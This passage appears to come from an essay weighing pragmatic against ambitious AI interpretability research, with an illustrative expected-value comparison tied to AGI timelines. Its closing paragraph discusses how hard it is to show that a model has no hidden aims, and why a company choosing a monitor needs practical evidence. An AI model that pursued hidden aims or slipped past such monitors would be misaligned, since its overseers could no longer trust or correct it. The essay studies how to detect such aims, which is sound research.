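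This standard is broader than DeepMind's because better performance counts as well as safety. It also covers the purpose Bau considers most important, helping people keep up with what AI systems know. Bau, like Orgad and colleagues, admires a study in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. A safety team might have had little reason to fund this work, but the researchers proposed a concrete use and showed that it worked.

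A false explanation can change a decision just as easily as a true one, and the definition alone would count both as actionable. The tests of validation and faithfulness therefore have to exclude the false ones. The standard also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Naming the decision helps, but the amount of evidence needed still depends on how bad it would be to get that decision wrong.

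Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree with Bau, because they want actionability to be a common yardstick and not a condition for every project. This leaves open how long a project can go without a practical result before anyone should worry.

### Facts, time and the meaning of understanding

Some of the dispute is about facts, which experiments can help settle. Goodfire's researchers think that networks are mostly legible, DeepMind thinks that only part of each network is, and Hendrycks doubts that a simple mechanism exists to find. Researchers could check whether Goodfire's descriptions of neurons predict what a model does on rare inputs, where Hendrycks would expect them to fail. The argument between Ngo and Shah is harder to test, and the evidence may come too late to help anyone choose. Ngo thinks that engineering without deeper principles reduces risk only if people get lucky,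 while Shah thinks that such work, taken together, reduces it substantially.

People who agree on all of these facts could still choose different research because they expect to have different amounts of time. Suppose an ambitious programme has a 5% chance of succeeding after ten years, and success would be worth 20 units. A pragmatic project has a 50% chance of producing something worth 1 unit within two years. (These numbers are invented.) If there is plenty of time, the expected values are

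$$0.05 \times 20 = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$$

so the ambitious programme is twice as good. Now suppose there is only a 40% chance that dangerous AI is more than ten years away, and that the ambitious programme is worthless if it finishes too late. Its expected value falls to 0.4, and the pragmatic project is better as long as it finishes in time.

DeepMind gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI is two to five years away. A commenter who defends Gao's programme replies that research is promising if it could lead somewhere in ten years with a lot of help from AI systems. Automation might shorten those ten years to two, but it would probably also make dangerous systems arrive sooner. Separately, Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will outlast them. Many pragmatic methods will certainly stop working at some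 point.

The value of adding a researcher to either kind of work also changes as people move between projects. DeepMind said that the next researcher would probably do more good outside ambitious research, not that such research should stop, and it admitted that it couldn't tell whether reverse-engineering was overcrowded. Anthropic's team has since moved toward pragmatic work too, so the argument that too few people do it is weaker than it was in 2025, and there is more reason to protect some long-term research.

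The remaining disagreement is about what counts as understanding. DeepMind would judge even ambitious research by its results on practical tasks. Gao would judge it by whether an explanation accounts for what the network computes, and would value progress on that even before anyone had found a use for it. Each standard suits a different purpose. A scientist who claims to have found a mechanism needs to meet Gao's standard, even if the finding never helps with safety. A company choosing a monitor needs DeepMind's standard, because it would gain little from a more faithful explanation if the monitor's error rate stayed the same.

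Neither standard is enough for someone who wants to show that a model has no hidden aims. Good results on proxy tasks don't reveal what the tasks failed to cover. Gao's programme might eventually do so, but a commenter on his post pointed out that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no structure elsewhere in the network could change the answer. The commenter considered settling for strong but inconclusive arguments, and asked why anyone would still call that ambitious.
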